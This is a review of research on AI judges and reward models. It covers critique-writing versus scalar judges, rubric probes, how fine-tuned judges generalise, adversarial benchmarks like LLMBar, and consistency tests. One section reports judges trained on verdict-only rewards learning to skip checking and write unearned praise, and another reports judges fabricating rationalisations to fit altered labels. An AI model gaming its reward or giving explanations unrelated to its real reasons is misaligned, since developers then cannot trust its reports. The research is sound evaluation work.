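In one of their examples, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The solution being graded overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and gives his savings as $42 instead of $34. An ordinary classifier, trained to label solutions as right or wrong, scored this solution 0.999, while the judge that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015. In a harder example, where the solution contains an algebra mistake, the classifier's score was 0.827 and the judge's was 0.438, so the checks helped but left the judge close to undecided.

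Without the written checks, the "Yes" probability was about as good as the classifier or slightly better, so the benefit comes mostly from the reasoning and little from having the model answer in words. Another advantage of the design is that the same model can also learn to solve problems, since both tasks use the same output layer. Adding correct solutions to the training data improved the judge on every task, although adding too many made it worse.

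The paper's headline gains include what any competent judge would add. The researchers trained their judges on grade-school maths, then used them to pick the best of 32 solutions to harder questions from MMLU:

| Questions | One solution, no judge | Best of 32, classifier | Best of 32, written checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
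| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, using the judge that writes out its checks raised accuracy by 15.6 points over a single attempt, while using the classifier, which outputs only one number per solution, raised it by 12.1 points. The advantage of written checks was larger on questions further from the training data.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge with written checks matched the classifier's best-of-32 result using 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five per problem. At 32 checks per solution, it wrote about 160 checks per problem, while the classifier produced 32 quick scores. The extra checks are worthwhile if generating solutions takes a lot of compute and the judge is small, as in this experiment, where a 9B judge graded solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro.

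Ankner and colleagues found that averaging over up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points. The gain was consistent only for solutions of one or two sentences. For longer solutions, averaging more than eight critiques lowered accuracy. Both papers date from August 2024 and used small models that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, as many later judges were.

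### What a reader gets from a critique

Apart from any effect on accuracy, a critique provides useful information that a score alone does not. A developer can see which requirement the judge thinks a response missed and check whether the judge is right. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) adds that critiques can suggest improvements, which another model can use to revise the response.

Generative judges also make it easy to change the rubric. A team that wants shorter answers can say so in the prompt. An ordinary scalar reward model learns one general standard of quality from its training pairs, and changing that standard usually requires collecting new pairs and retraining.

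### Small scalar models with better data

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the best case for plain scores in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley–Terry loss. All their improvements were to the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, human annotators checked pairs with the help of search engines, code execution and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then tested a reward model on these pairs. For each mistake it made, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs, and a group of strong language models relabelled them with human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

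The second stage was automated. A pair was kept if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair. A second reward model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

Human curation seems to have been necessary. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a separate test of one round, labels from language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The annotators' tools also mattered, since annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 for those who followed the full procedure.

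| Model | Type | Average of seven benchmarks | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | Score only | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | Score only | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama) | Score only | 85.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Score only | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Writes | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| J1, 70B | Writes | – | 60.0 |
| o3-mini (high), prompted | Reasons at length | – | 86.2 |

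The 1.7B model has a higher average than the best earlier scalar model, which is about forty times its size, although it scores lower on both versions of RewardBench. The 20-point gap with J1 on JudgeBench comes partly from J1 being graded more strictly. J1's verdict has to be right with the two responses in both orders, so guessing would get 25%, while a scalar model scores each response separately and would get 50% by guessing.

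OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, still beat the 8B scalar model overall. It led by 14 points on reasoning questions and 21 on coding, but trailed by 9 on knowledge questions. This makes sense because a judge can work through a logic puzzle or trace a program step by step, but it can't work out a fact it never learned.

The scalar models' lead over other judges may come entirely from the data, since nobody in this comparison trained a generative judge on the same 26 million pairs, so these results don't show that scalar models are the better design. The data also depended on generative judges, because language models relabelled many of the pairs, using several votes for each label. In effect, a small scalar model learned to reproduce the result of that slow process in a single step.

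### A score for each rubric item

A judge that outputs only a score can still use a rubric. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which every science question has its own rubric, with six to eleven weighted criteria in the test data. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these decisions. By the time the researchers compared their policies, a run had produced 25,600 responses, which required roughly 190,000 decisions at seven or eight criteria per response.

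They compared three ways of getting a decision from the same Qwen3 model:

- **Generative:** the model writes 1 or 0.
- **Token probability:** the probability of "Yes" is compared with that of "No".
- **Probe:** a simple linear classifier reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. Training changes only the classifier and leaves the language model as it was.

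The classifier learned from GPT-4o's decisions. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, it trains on single decisions and needs no pairs.

On 300 unseen questions, the 1.7B model's written verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.443 against GPT-4o's labels, compared with 0.449 for the token probabilities and 0.835 for the probe. Macro-F1 averages performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria. The small model apparently encoded much of the necessary information but didn't produce reliable answers from it. Most mistakes in the written verdicts were undeserved passes. For example, the written verdict, unlike the probe, passed a response that correctly named hydrogen fusion as the source of a star's energy but didn't explain that mass turns into energy, as the criterion required.

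Xie and colleagues then trained the same 4B policy with different judges. GPT-4o graded the results on 100 held-out questions.

| Judge supplying the reward | Policy's final score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.232 |
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.506 |
| Generative, 8B | 0.594 |

The 8B generative judge needed 24.98 hours of judging time, 10.7 times the 2.33 hours needed by the 1.7B probe. Using the probe reduced total training time much less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because reward calls run in parallel and the policy still has to generate its responses. The saving also reflects model size, since the generative judge has 4.7 times as many parameters. Labeling 500 responses with GPT-4o to prepare the probe cost about $2.43.

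The difference in policy quality is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the generative judge, overlap heavily, and each result comes from one training run. The probe also had an advantage because GPT-4o both supplied its training labels and graded the final policies, while the generative judge had no training on GPT-4o's decisions. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained model on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained model on 6. This confirms that the training worked, but the team didn't compare the two trained policies with each other.

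The experiment also provides little evidence about critiques, because the generative judge wrote none. The researchers didn't fine-tune that judge either. In the earlier test, fine-tuning raised the score of the 1.7B model's written verdicts from 0.443 to 0.708, much closer to the probe's score but still below it. They didn't use this fine-tuned version to train a policy. The result is best read as evidence that a trained classifier that needs little compute can replace a prompted model that answers yes or no. Huang and colleagues had already trained small DeBERTa classifiers that came close to some early judges on those judges' own tests.

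The 8B probe had the highest agreement with GPT-4o on the fixed test, at 0.864, but produced the worst trained policy. In eight groups of four responses that the researchers examined, it gave every response a reward above 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so tiny differences in reward, which may be noise, determine which responses it reinforces. Developers who use a probe for training should check that its rewards still vary as the policy improves.

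### Are critiques the real reasons for the verdict?

A critique is useful for checking a verdict only if it is related to how the judge reached that verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that pick the right response also give the reasons people give. They took human comparisons with written explanations and had GPT-5 split each explanation into a checklist of separate points. The judge then listed its five main reasons, and another model matched them to the checklist, using each reason at most once. They call the average share of human points matched by the judge's reasons "rationale consistency".

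In one case, a user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human grader preferred response B because response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, but noted that B omitted the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 identified three of the grader's four points, including the missing name, and compared the lengths with the limit. o3-mini identified none of them. It praised B's emoji and the heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

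The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points that human graders made. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because two people wouldn't give identical reasons either, and a judge may notice a real flaw that the grader left out. The differences between models are more informative. The two OpenAI models were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

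Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with GRPO and found that rewarding only the right verdict made the judges' reasons worse. They also trained judges with a reward that covers both the verdict and the reasons. This reward is 0 if the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is right, the reward is higher the earlier the judge lists reasons that match a checklist. For a right verdict and a four-point checklist, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 if only the judge's first and third reasons match, and (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16 if only the fourth and fifth match.

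| Measure | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered, general test | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Human points recovered, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

When only the verdict was rewarded, the judge learned to skip the laborious checking and write praise for the winner, without losing accuracy in training. Rewarding the reasons as well largely removed this behavior, although the gain in creative writing was small. It also improved the verdicts, raising the 30B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 75.7% to 82.0%. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge.

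The paper calls correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model hides its aims from its developers. The experiment's results don't require such intent, because a reward based only on whether the verdict is right doesn't depend on the critique.

Rationale consistency also can't show that a critique caused the verdict. A judge could choose the longer response because of its length and then list the same points as a human grader. In one failed experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

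*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) ran a causal test of judges' explanations by changing the labels attached to the texts under review. The judges often produced rationalisations to fit the altered labels. Structured step-by-step prompts were one of two remedies that reduced the problem. The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

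A judge can recover more human points by listing more reasons, so Wang and colleagues limited the list to five in their tests. *EnGRICH* (2026), a later paper that trains judges on human critiques, uses a measure that also lowers the score for reasons that match no human point. The score is 2M/(a + h), where M is the number of matches, a is the number of reasons the judge gives and h is the number the human gives. A judge that matches three of four human points recovers 75% of them whether it lists five reasons or ten, but its score on this measure is 0.67 with five reasons and 0.43 with ten.

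### Which design suits which job

A well-trained scalar model is the sensible default for choosing among many responses to ordinary chat requests, and for reinforcement learning with a fixed idea of quality. It is fast, it has no position bias, and nobody would read thousands of critiques. If the criteria change from one question to the next, a probe for each criterion may be enough, provided that the developers have labels from a judge they trust.

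Writing a critique before the verdict is worth the extra computation when the judge has to work something out, as when it grades maths or code or checks a strict word limit. It is most worthwhile when the judge grades few responses and each mistake has serious consequences. This does not establish whether such a judge is also harder for a policy to exploit.

People who use critiques to debug a model should check each claim in a critique against the response. For example, if the critique says that an advert exceeds 100 characters, they can count the characters.

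## Do fine-tuned judges work on formats and tasks they were not trained on?

The first fine-tuned judges performed fairly well on new data in a familiar format, but badly on new formats. Huang and colleagues found this by running PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on each other's test sets. They concluded that none of the four could replace GPT-4 as a general judge, and that fine-tuning was the cause. Their evidence for the cause is weaker, because they didn't test the same models before fine-tuning.

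### The judges on each other's tests

The researchers used the released judges and changed the prompts as little as possible. For Prometheus's test, they prompted JudgeLM to score one response instead of two. For the other tests, they prompted Prometheus to give two scores at once. They also had it grade each response separately and counted the higher-scoring response as the winner.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
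|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B, two scores at once | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus-13B, one response at a time | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.73 |
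| GPT-4 preview, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The first three tests compare pairs of responses, and a judge trained on pairs can do well on pairs from another team's test. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and the larger Auto-J beat it by 3 points. PandaLM and JudgeLM had much more trouble going from pairs to single responses. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, came close to GPT-3.5 on Prometheus's test, although only 960 of its training examples were single responses.

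Prometheus's 24.6% is below the 33% that guessing among three options would give, so it probably reflects trouble with the format more than poor judgment. Grading one response at a time raised the figure to 54.2%. That may still understate what Prometheus can do, because a five-point scale produces many ties, which count as errors whenever the label names a winner, and the adapted prompts left out the reference answer that Prometheus relies on.

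The four judges also did worse on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, where they matched the human label 48.7% to 55.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. PandaLM did best here, although it was the weakest of the three pairwise judges on the other tests. The researchers didn't run the same questions with a single turn, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the second turn.

Huang and colleagues say the judges lost their ability to generalise, which assumes the base models had it to begin with. JudgeLM's developers started from Vicuna, which often ignored the required format in an early experiment by Zheng and colleagues, so Vicuna may not have had much flexibility to lose.

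### When the wrong answer looks better

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the test set with polished wrong answers. It has 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 ordinary pairs from existing data sets and edited them until one response was clearly better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial and fall into four groups.

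| Group | Pairs | Source of the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | A good answer to a similar instruction from the same data set |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an answer that seems helpful but isn't |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers' own work |

In one Neighbor pair, the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with a side length of 4. The better response is just "96". The worse one explains the general formula in two fluent sentences and never applies it.

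The researchers then kept only the pairs that were hard for ChatGPT. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts agreed 95% of the time on a sample of the adversarial pairs.

The table combines results from both papers. The adversarial column is the average of the four groups.

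| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 26.7% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 28.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 25.0% |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 79.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, prompted | 77.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 73.1% |

ChatGPT and Llama 2 had no judge training, but like the four fine-tuned judges, they scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT's score is low partly because the filter removed most of the pairs it could judge correctly. The filter didn't use Llama 2, so its low score suggests that many general models of the time had the same weakness. LLMBar is good evidence that the early judges preferred polish to substance, but not that fine-tuning caused this preference. The fine-tuned judges' results on the ordinary pairs are more damaging, since they scored 7 to 26 points below the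 two weaker general models.

(Huang and colleagues label their GPT-4 as the November 2023 preview. Its scores are identical in all five groups to those Zeng and colleagues had reported for the June 2023 version, so they probably come from that paper.)

Prometheus again did better in its own format. Huang and colleagues gave it a pairwise prompt, while Zeng and colleagues had the 13B version grade each response separately with a rubric about following instructions, and counted a tie as half right. Without a reference answer, it scored 47.7% on the adversarial pairs. It gave both responses the same score in 47% of the pairs and chose correctly in about 46% of the rest. With a reference answer written by GPT-4, it scored 59.7%, with ties in 40% of the pairs and correct choices in about 66% of the rest. The two papers used different sizes of Prometheus, but the comparison suggests that its 25.0%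 with the pairwise prompt was low largely because the format was unfamiliar.

### Single criteria and new prompts

A developer may only want to know whether an answer is true, or whether it is safe. Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuned judges on these narrower tasks, using HaluEval for factual errors, ToxicChat for toxic language and SALAD-Bench for choosing the safer of two responses.

| Judge | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, summaries | HaluEval, dialogue | SALAD-Bench |
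|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | – | – | – | 82.5% |
| PandaLM-7B | – | – | – | 57.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 98.8% |

The fine-tuned judges did worse than GPT-4 in every comparison. On ToxicChat, Auto-J was 87.4% accurate and GPT-4 was 94.5% accurate. Some of the gap on HaluEval is probably due to a lack of knowledge. GPT-3.5 was no better than Auto-J at checking answers to questions.

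The researchers then tested the judges with their original prompts, which didn't mention the specific criterion. This made almost no difference on HaluEval, where Auto-J's accuracy on questions went from 58.3% to 59.6% and Prometheus's from 47.9% to 48.9%. The result is worse for Prometheus, because its developers built it to follow a rubric, while Auto-J's developers had removed the criteria from its input. It also fits the finding that Prometheus did almost as well on its own test when its developers trained it without rubrics.

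Huang and colleagues take this to mean that both judges had lost the ability to understand instructions. In their own tests on SALAD-Bench, however, Auto-J scored 71.8% with its usual prompt and 86.9% when the prompt asked about safety, so the new wording did have an effect.

Two common prompting techniques didn't help the fine-tuned judges either. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0%, but JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving the verdict first and their scores barely changed. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on the same test from 68.2% to 41.1% and left PandaLM's at 69.0%. The paper says that both techniques greatly improved the proprietary models, but the examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on this test from 75.8% to 64.9%. The failure with examples is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuned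 judges in particular.

It is hard to prompt a judge to reason first if it was trained to give its verdict first, so Huang and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained three versions of JudgeLM-7B: one on scores alone, one on JudgeLM's original reasons followed by the scores, and one on new reasons from o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. Accuracy on SALAD-Bench was 85.6% with scores alone, 75.2% with the original reasons and 72.4% with o1-preview's.

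This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks, because o1-preview was explaining scores that GPT-4 had already given. A judge trained on such explanations learns to justify a verdict, which may not help it reach the right one. JudgeLRM, which learned from its own reasoning, matched human labels better than judges fine-tuned on the same data.

### Are these judges only classifiers?

Huang and colleagues conclude that all these failures occur because fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier". They mean a model that has learned to sort one fixed kind of input into a few categories and no longer makes much use of a language model's broader abilities.

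To test the claim, they compared their small DeBERTa classifiers with two versions of a 7B Vicuna, which is about 20 times the size, trained on the same data. One version wrote its verdict as text, and the other had a new output layer that could only produce a label or a number.

| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writes text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
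| Vicuna, picks a label | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, picks a label | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

Removing Vicuna's ability to write text barely changed its results. The researchers think DeBERTa failed on Auto-J's test because it reads at most 512 tokens and many of the examples are longer. DeBERTa's result on PandaLM's test is a little less impressive than it looks, because its F1 score was 51.8, compared with 60.8 for the version of Vicuna that writes text.

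The three models' scores also correlated closely with one another on Prometheus's test (0.95 to 0.98), but much less closely with GPT-4's (0.62 to 0.63).

These results show that a simple classifier can pass most of the early judges' own tests, but not that the larger judges work the same way. When most of the bad responses are obvious, a model that checks whether a response follows the instruction and one that only detects broken text will both get high scores. All three models were trained on the same labels, so it isn't surprising that their verdicts are similar. But on Prometheus's test they agreed with one another more closely than with the labels, where the correlations were about 0.83 to 0.85, which suggests that they learned some of the same shortcuts.

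If the mechanism were the same, the models should also fail the same way on unfamiliar data. The researchers report such a comparison only for LLMBar, in a longer version of the paper, and the results differ. DeBERTa averaged 39.9% on the adversarial pairs, compared with 25.0% to 31.1% for the four released judges. In the GPTInst group it scored 42.4%, while none of the four scored above 26.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer it. That may be part of the explanation, but two reward models that Zeng and colleagues tested, which only output a score, averaged 31.1% and 38.0%.

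The early judges can reasonably be described as classifiers when they graded data like their training data. But this has not been shown to explain why they failed on other data, because model size, missing knowledge and awkward prompts could each cause some of the same failures.

### Sending the uncertain cases to GPT-4

Because a fine-tuned judge may be unreliable on unfamiliar cases, Huang and colleagues propose CascadedEval, in which the judge grades everything first and GPT-4 regrades the half of the cases where the judge was least confident.

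They measure confidence with entropy. As the judge writes its output, it gives every token in its vocabulary *V* a probability of coming next. For an output of *T* tokens, the average entropy is

H = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p(v at step t) · log p(v at step t)

Low entropy means high confidence. If the judge assigns 95% probability to "A" and 5% to "B", the entropy at that step is 0.20. If it assigns 50% to each, the entropy is 0.69. The paper calls the result of this formula a confidence score and treats higher values as more confident. But the formula as printed gives higher values when the judge is less confident, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign when they used it.

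Some inputs are easy for any language model, so the researchers also subtract the base model's entropy from the judge's:

D = H(judge) − H(base model)

Suppose the base model is split 60–40 on the same step, which gives an entropy of 0.67. D is then 0.20 − 0.67 = −0.47 for the confident judge and 0.69 − 0.67 = +0.02 for the undecided one. A strongly negative D means fine-tuning made the model much more certain, which suggests the case resembles its training data. The fine-tuned judge would therefore grade the first case, and GPT-4 would grade the second.

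The table shows the average over SALAD-Bench and the three pairwise tests.

| Judge | Alone | Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | Least confident half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

The "random half" column isn't in the paper. It is the midpoint between the judge's and GPT-4's scores, which is the expected result of sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4. More than half of the improvement comes from GPT-4 grading half of the cases, and about 3 points come from choosing the right half. That is still a useful gain at half the API cost.

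The subtraction seems to add little. On the half of the cases where JudgeLM was most confident, its average accuracy was 79.6% with plain entropy and 79.1% with the base model's entropy subtracted. For Auto-J, the figures were 73.6% and 74.0%. Averaging entropy over the whole output may also work poorly for a judge like Auto-J that writes a long critique, because most of the entropy then reflects uncertainty about wording.

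CascadedEval loses some of the benefits of an open judge because it still sends half of the data to a proprietary provider. A team could avoid this by sending the difficult half to a large open-weight model instead. The version of the paper published in 2025 omits CascadedEval and lists the lack of a solution as a limitation.

### More formats, newer responses and new questions

Prometheus 2 addresses the format problem most directly by handling both single responses and pairs, and FARE later covered five formats. Both show that a fine-tuned judge can handle several formats if its training data are varied. They are weaker evidence of how a judge performs on formats that its developers left out of training.

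Whatever format a judge uses, the models it grades keep improving. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used olympiad-style maths problems with known answers and split the models answering them into an older, weaker group, which included Gemma 2 9B, and a newer, stronger group, which included Llama 3.3 70B. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair has one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

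They trained three base models on solutions from one group or the other, using example judgments written by GPT-4o. The figures below are for models trained with both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, and tested on problems that weren't in the training data. A verdict counts only if it is right with the two solutions shown in either order, so guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | Untrained: older / newer solutions | Trained on older: older / newer solutions | Trained on newer: newer solutions |
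|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% / 27.8% | 58.5% / 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8% / 29.1% | 56.7% / 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8% / 38.0% | 71.4% / 65.2% | 71.1% |

The judges trained on older solutions scored 3 to 6 points lower on newer ones. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to generalise, but the untrained models also scored 3 to 5 points lower. Newer solutions seem harder to judge, perhaps because they come from stronger models, whose mistakes are less obvious.

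The gain from replacing old training data is a fairer measure of how much that data hurts a judge. It was 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points for the three models. These gains are worthwhile, but the outdated judges still beat the untrained models on newer solutions by 24 to 28 points, so they kept roughly three-quarters or more of the benefit of up-to-date training. With ordinary fine-tuning alone, newer data added no more than 2 points.

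The paper also recommends updating an old judge with some newer solutions as an alternative to training a new one, but its detailed results are less encouraging than its summary. Ministral's DPO judge scored 54.9% on newer solutions before the update and 54.8% after it, while a judge trained on newer solutions from the start scored 59.2%. For Llama, the update made up about half of the difference between the old judge and one trained on newer solutions.

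New questions often lowered judges' scores more than new response models did. The judges trained on newer solutions scored 65.2%, 67.3% and 81.3% on fresh solutions to problems from their training data, but 59.3%, 60.9% and 71.1% on unfamiliar problems. The drop was 6 to 10 points, and was greatest for the largest judge. The untrained Mistral model scored about the same on both sets of problems (37.7% and 38.0%), so the trained judge had probably memorised something about the problems, such as their answers. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training data, even with new responses, will therefore overestimate its performance on new questions.

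When the researchers repeated the experiment with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the drop on newer responses was smaller. Both sets have verifiable answers, so the results may not carry over to open-ended chat, where a judge has no answer to memorise.

### Consistency on close comparisons

Results on the SAGE benchmark, released in December 2025, are more favourable to fine-tuning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges without human labels by measuring whether they contradict themselves. The benchmark has 650 questions with six answers each. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality and come from a much newer model than most of the judges had seen in training.

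The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question, and may call a tie. The benchmark has two measures:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of the 15 pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.
- **Weak total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, has no consistent ranking.

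Lower is better for both. The table shows six fine-tuned judges and their base models on the hard version.

| Base model | Fine-tuned judge | Instability, base → judge | Violations, base → judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | M-Prometheus-3B | 0.687 → 0.490 | 11.2 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JudgeLRM-3B | 0.687 → 0.757 | 11.2 → 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | M-Prometheus-7B | 0.815 → 0.528 | 12.4 → 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLRM-7B | 0.815 → 0.643 | 12.4 → 10.3 |
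| Mistral-7B | Prometheus 2 7B | 0.765 → 0.592 | 11.6 → 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.573 → 0.440 | 8.9 → 6.6 |

Five of the six judges were more consistent than their base models. Feng and colleagues suggest that JudgeLRM-3B got worse because a small model is more likely to learn the flaws in its training data. This comparison has the control that Huang and colleagues' tests lacked. It is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning generally makes a judge less reliable on new material.

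A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect score on both measures, and so would one that called every pair a tie. A judge that picked one of the three verdicts at random would have an instability of 0.667. Three of the four base models had a higher instability than that, which points to a strong position bias. Much of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore be a reduction in position bias. Developers can reduce that bias without making the judge any better at telling good answers from bad, which is almost exactly what JudgeLM's swap augmentation did.

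Feng and colleagues argue that their measures also track accuracy. Across 13 general models, instability had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. None of these models was a fine-tuned judge, so the relationship may not hold for judges trained specifically to be consistent.

If the six answers have a true ranking, the number of verdicts that must change to make them all consistent is the minimum number of errors. Prometheus 2 averaged 9.5 such violations in 30 verdicts, so at least 32% of its verdicts on these close comparisons were wrong.

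The choice of base model mattered more than judge training in this test. Qwen3-4B, a general model that Feng and colleagues prompted but did not fine-tune, was more consistent than all six fine-tuned judges, four of which are larger. Its instability was 0.388, and it had 6.1 violations.

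## How do fine-tuned judges compare with prompted frontier models?

On hard questions with a right answer, the best prompted frontier models now judge far more accurately than the fine-tuned judges that researchers have tested. On some other tasks, a small fine-tuned judge matches or outperforms them. The result also depends on which model the judge is compared with. A fine-tuned judge can do better than its own base model, worse than a newer general model of the same size, and much worse than the best proprietary model.

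### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison tests every judge on the same items, shows pairwise judges each pair of answers in both orders, and uses labels that don't come from any of the judges being compared.

Small models' verdicts depend heavily on the order of the answers. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four open-weight judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Swapping the answers changed 32% to 50% of the verdicts, but repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed none. When the swap changed a verdict, the original was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the verdict stayed the same, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. A test that shows each pair only once therefore counts about half of the order-dependent verdicts as correct.

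Independent labels are harder to get. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten general models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, as judges of 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. The judges were given the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the labels came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict, that verdict became the label, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. A mistake shared by nearly all the models would therefore count as correct, and a better judge that avoided it would be marked wrong. The result still suggests that current general models rarely disagree when given the correct answer, which leaves little for judge training to improve.

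### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* gets its labels from questions with known answers. Its developers built the pairs in four steps:

1. They collected difficult questions from exams, logic puzzles, and maths and coding contests.
2. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked the answers.
3. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.
4. They paired a right answer with a wrong one.

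This produced 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can tell very little from style or length about which is right. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561.

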